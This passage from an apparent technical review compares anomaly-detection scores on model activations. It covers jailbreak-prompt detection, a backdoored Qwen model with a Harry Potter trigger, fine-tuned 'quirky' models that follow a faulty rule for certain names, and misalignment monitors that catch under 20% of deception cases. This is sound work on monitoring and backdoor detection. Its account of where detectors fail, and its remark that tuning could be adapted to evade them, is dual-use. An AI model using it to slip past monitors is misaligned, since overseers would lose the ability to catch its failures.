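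This supports using directions, but not the vMF assumption of equal spread, since Mahalanobis++ still estimates a full covariance matrix. Nearest-neighbour search on unit vectors missed 48.9% on average. The comparison somewhat favours Mahalanobis++, which uses the class labels of the familiar images, while nearest-neighbour search does not.

Projecting vectors onto the unit sphere also doesn't always work best. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divided each vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 puts it on the sphere. Over 12 image models, the average share missed was 37.2% at β = 0 and 36.0% at β = 1. Choosing β separately for each model, using only familiar images, lowered it to 35.3%. For one vision transformer, using β = 1 raised the share from 35.7% to 38.7%. They also warn that someone able to influence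 the features could adapt such tuning to evade a detector.

Nearest-neighbour scores did better than Mahalanobis distance on recordings of machines, the reverse of their ranking in the ImageNet tests. In *Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026), nearest-neighbour cosine scored 64.2% and Mahalanobis distance scored 57.1% on the same unit vectors. Some normal recordings were far from the overall mean but close to a single reference recording. The Mahalanobis score used only one centre here, compared with 1,000 in the ImageNet tests, which may explain the reversal. An analyst with an unlabelled set of prompts is in a situation more like that of the sound study.

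### Comparisons on language-model activations

Cosine and Mahalanobis scores performed almost equally well in an early comparison on language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) applied both scores to the same last-token activations from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Both had AUROCs of at least 0.99 when the unfamiliar texts came from entirely different datasets, and both averaged 0.92 when the texts were new kinds of banking or travel request.

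Cosine had a clear advantage only when data were scarce. With one example per class of film-review sentences, its AUROC was 0.95, while Mahalanobis distance was at chance. Liu and colleagues attributed cosine's success to activations spreading evenly in all directions, but the later measurements of Llama contradict this. A simpler explanation for the one-example result is that so few examples cannot determine a covariance matrix.

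In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) also kept the vectors fixed, but used nine numbers that summarise how a text's activations change across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B. The reference sets contained only normal texts. The table gives AUROCs on new texts, with normal and abnormal texts matched for length. Saghir trained the labelled classifier only on toxic chat and hate speech.

| Abnormal texts | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Labelled linear classifier |
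|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 0.475 | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Spam | 0.678 | 0.742 | – |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.421 | 0.657 | – |

Accounting for covariance improved detection of spam and perhaps of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, but the jailbreak test had only 18 texts per class. On the other two tasks, both distances ranked abnormal texts as slightly more normal than the normal ones, although the classifier found a useful signal in the same nine numbers.

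The reversal occurred because the hateful texts were more tightly clustered than the normal texts. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of the group's centre from that mean plus the group's spread around its centre. Relative to normal texts, the hateful texts' more distant centre added 0.38 to their average, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.08. Scaling to unit length does not reliably fix this. On another set of toxic comments, it raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.521, with a 95% interval that still included 0.5.

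Saghir's matching for length also affected the results. A score adapted from a hallucination detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam before matching and 0.530 afterwards, so most of its apparent success came from differences in text length.

One result clearly favours angles. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. It divides prompts into 518 groups of ten and scores each group by how far the activations diverge. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing the obsession stood out by 6.2 standard deviations with cosine distance and 3.2 with Euclidean distance. The test scores groups rather than individual prompts and does not include Mahalanobis distance.

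The comparisons by Liu and colleagues, by Saghir and in the backdoor study vary only the score within each test. None includes a fitted vMF distribution, so they don't show how a vMF mixture would compare with Mahalanobis distance on a language model.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe inputs for six language models. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87. Their own two methods, which convert activations into a larger set of mostly inactive features and score each input against its nearest cluster, averaged 0.88 and 0.89. A linear classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples averaged 0.99, so labels improved detection far more than a better model of safe inputs did.

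### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In all these tests, something about the input itself is unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect ordinary questions that a model answers for an unusual reason. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt contained "Alice" or another name from the same group, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained "Bob" or another name from a second group. A faulty rule might check only the last digit of a sum, for example, and it sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

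The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set of easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test set contained much harder questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. No name or question appeared in both sets, so a detector could not succeed by memorising the trusted names. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only two names, which suggests that detectors had relied on the names.

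Johnston and colleagues compared activations with other features, including attribution, which estimates how much the choice between "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. "Probe shift" similarly estimates how much such replacements would mislead a small classifier trained to predict the model's answers. Quantum entropy is a variant of Mahalanobis distance that also looks for directions in which the unlabelled test data vary unusually widely. The table gives AUROCs averaged over tasks.

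| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test data | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

LOF has the higher average for each kind of feature, but its lead on activations is small and depends on the averaging method. In Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did better on seven of nine tasks when Johnston and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of individual layers instead of combining the layers' scores. They did not test a cosine or vMF score, so we can't tell from this experiment how angle-based scores compare with these detectors.

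Quantum entropy's advantage depends on having a batch of test data that already contains many anomalies. The method could therefore help clean up a dataset, but it could not catch the first anomaly to appear.

### Results by task

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table shows AUROCs for activations, with scores combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis |
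|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.532 |
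| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.365 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and often close to chance elsewhere. Some of the failures occurred simply because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. This was true of the hemisphere and science questions, and apparently of sentence implication. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's published averages match the task results only if all ten tasks are included. Excluding these three raises Llama's average from 0.741 to 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.762 to 0.843 for LOF, which puts Mahalanobis distance ahead.

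Anomalies were still harder to detect in Llama than in Mistral. On the five tasks in the table that both models learned, LOF averaged 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. Anomalies in the sentiment task were hard to detect in both models, even though both had learned the faulty rule.

In the science data, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Normal test prompts therefore differed from the trusted set in both answer and difficulty, which may have contributed to AUROCs below 0.5.

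Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlation shows that both detectors do well on the same tasks and layers, but they could still flag different prompts.

Changing the features sometimes mattered much more than changing the anomaly score. For sentence implication in Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution. For sentiment, attribution did worse than activations, at 0.432 compared with 0.658. Simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve the average AUROC.

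It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. LOF on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.841 when the faulty rule gave the correct answer and 0.807 when it gave a wrong one. LOF therefore did not depend on the model being wrong, as a detector of unusual reasoning should not. But the fine-tuned model must also recognise which group a name belongs to, and a detector could respond to that alone. A test that changed the name group without changing the reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

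### Why ordinary questions are harder than unfamiliar text

Unfamiliar text can differ from the reference set in subject, vocabulary and format, all of which affect the activations. In Saghir's tests, a cosine nearest-neighbour score separated sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for toxic chat was only 0.30. A Bob prompt contains the same kind of question as an Alice prompt, so a detector has to distinguish the effect of the faulty rule from normal variation between questions.

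Harder test questions also move normal activations away from the trusted set, which makes anomalies harder to detect. Suppose difficulty moves an activation 3 units from the trusted mean, and the faulty rule moves it another unit at right angles. Its distance from the mean rises only from 3 to 3.16. A detector that had learned the second direction from labelled examples would measure the full unit.

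Johnston and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires labels, so an analyst looking for an unknown anomaly cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

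*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar limit with more realistic failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a safety classifier raised the average share of misaligned cases caught by 7 percentage points. The Mahalanobis score helped most on datasets whose activations looked clearly unusual. On insecure code and deception in function calls, every method caught less than 20% of misaligned cases.

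Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, for instance to choose which training examples to inspect. For high-stakes use, they call for better detectors and for benchmarks closer to the intended task, since a near-perfect result on addition did not hold for sentiment, even in the same model.
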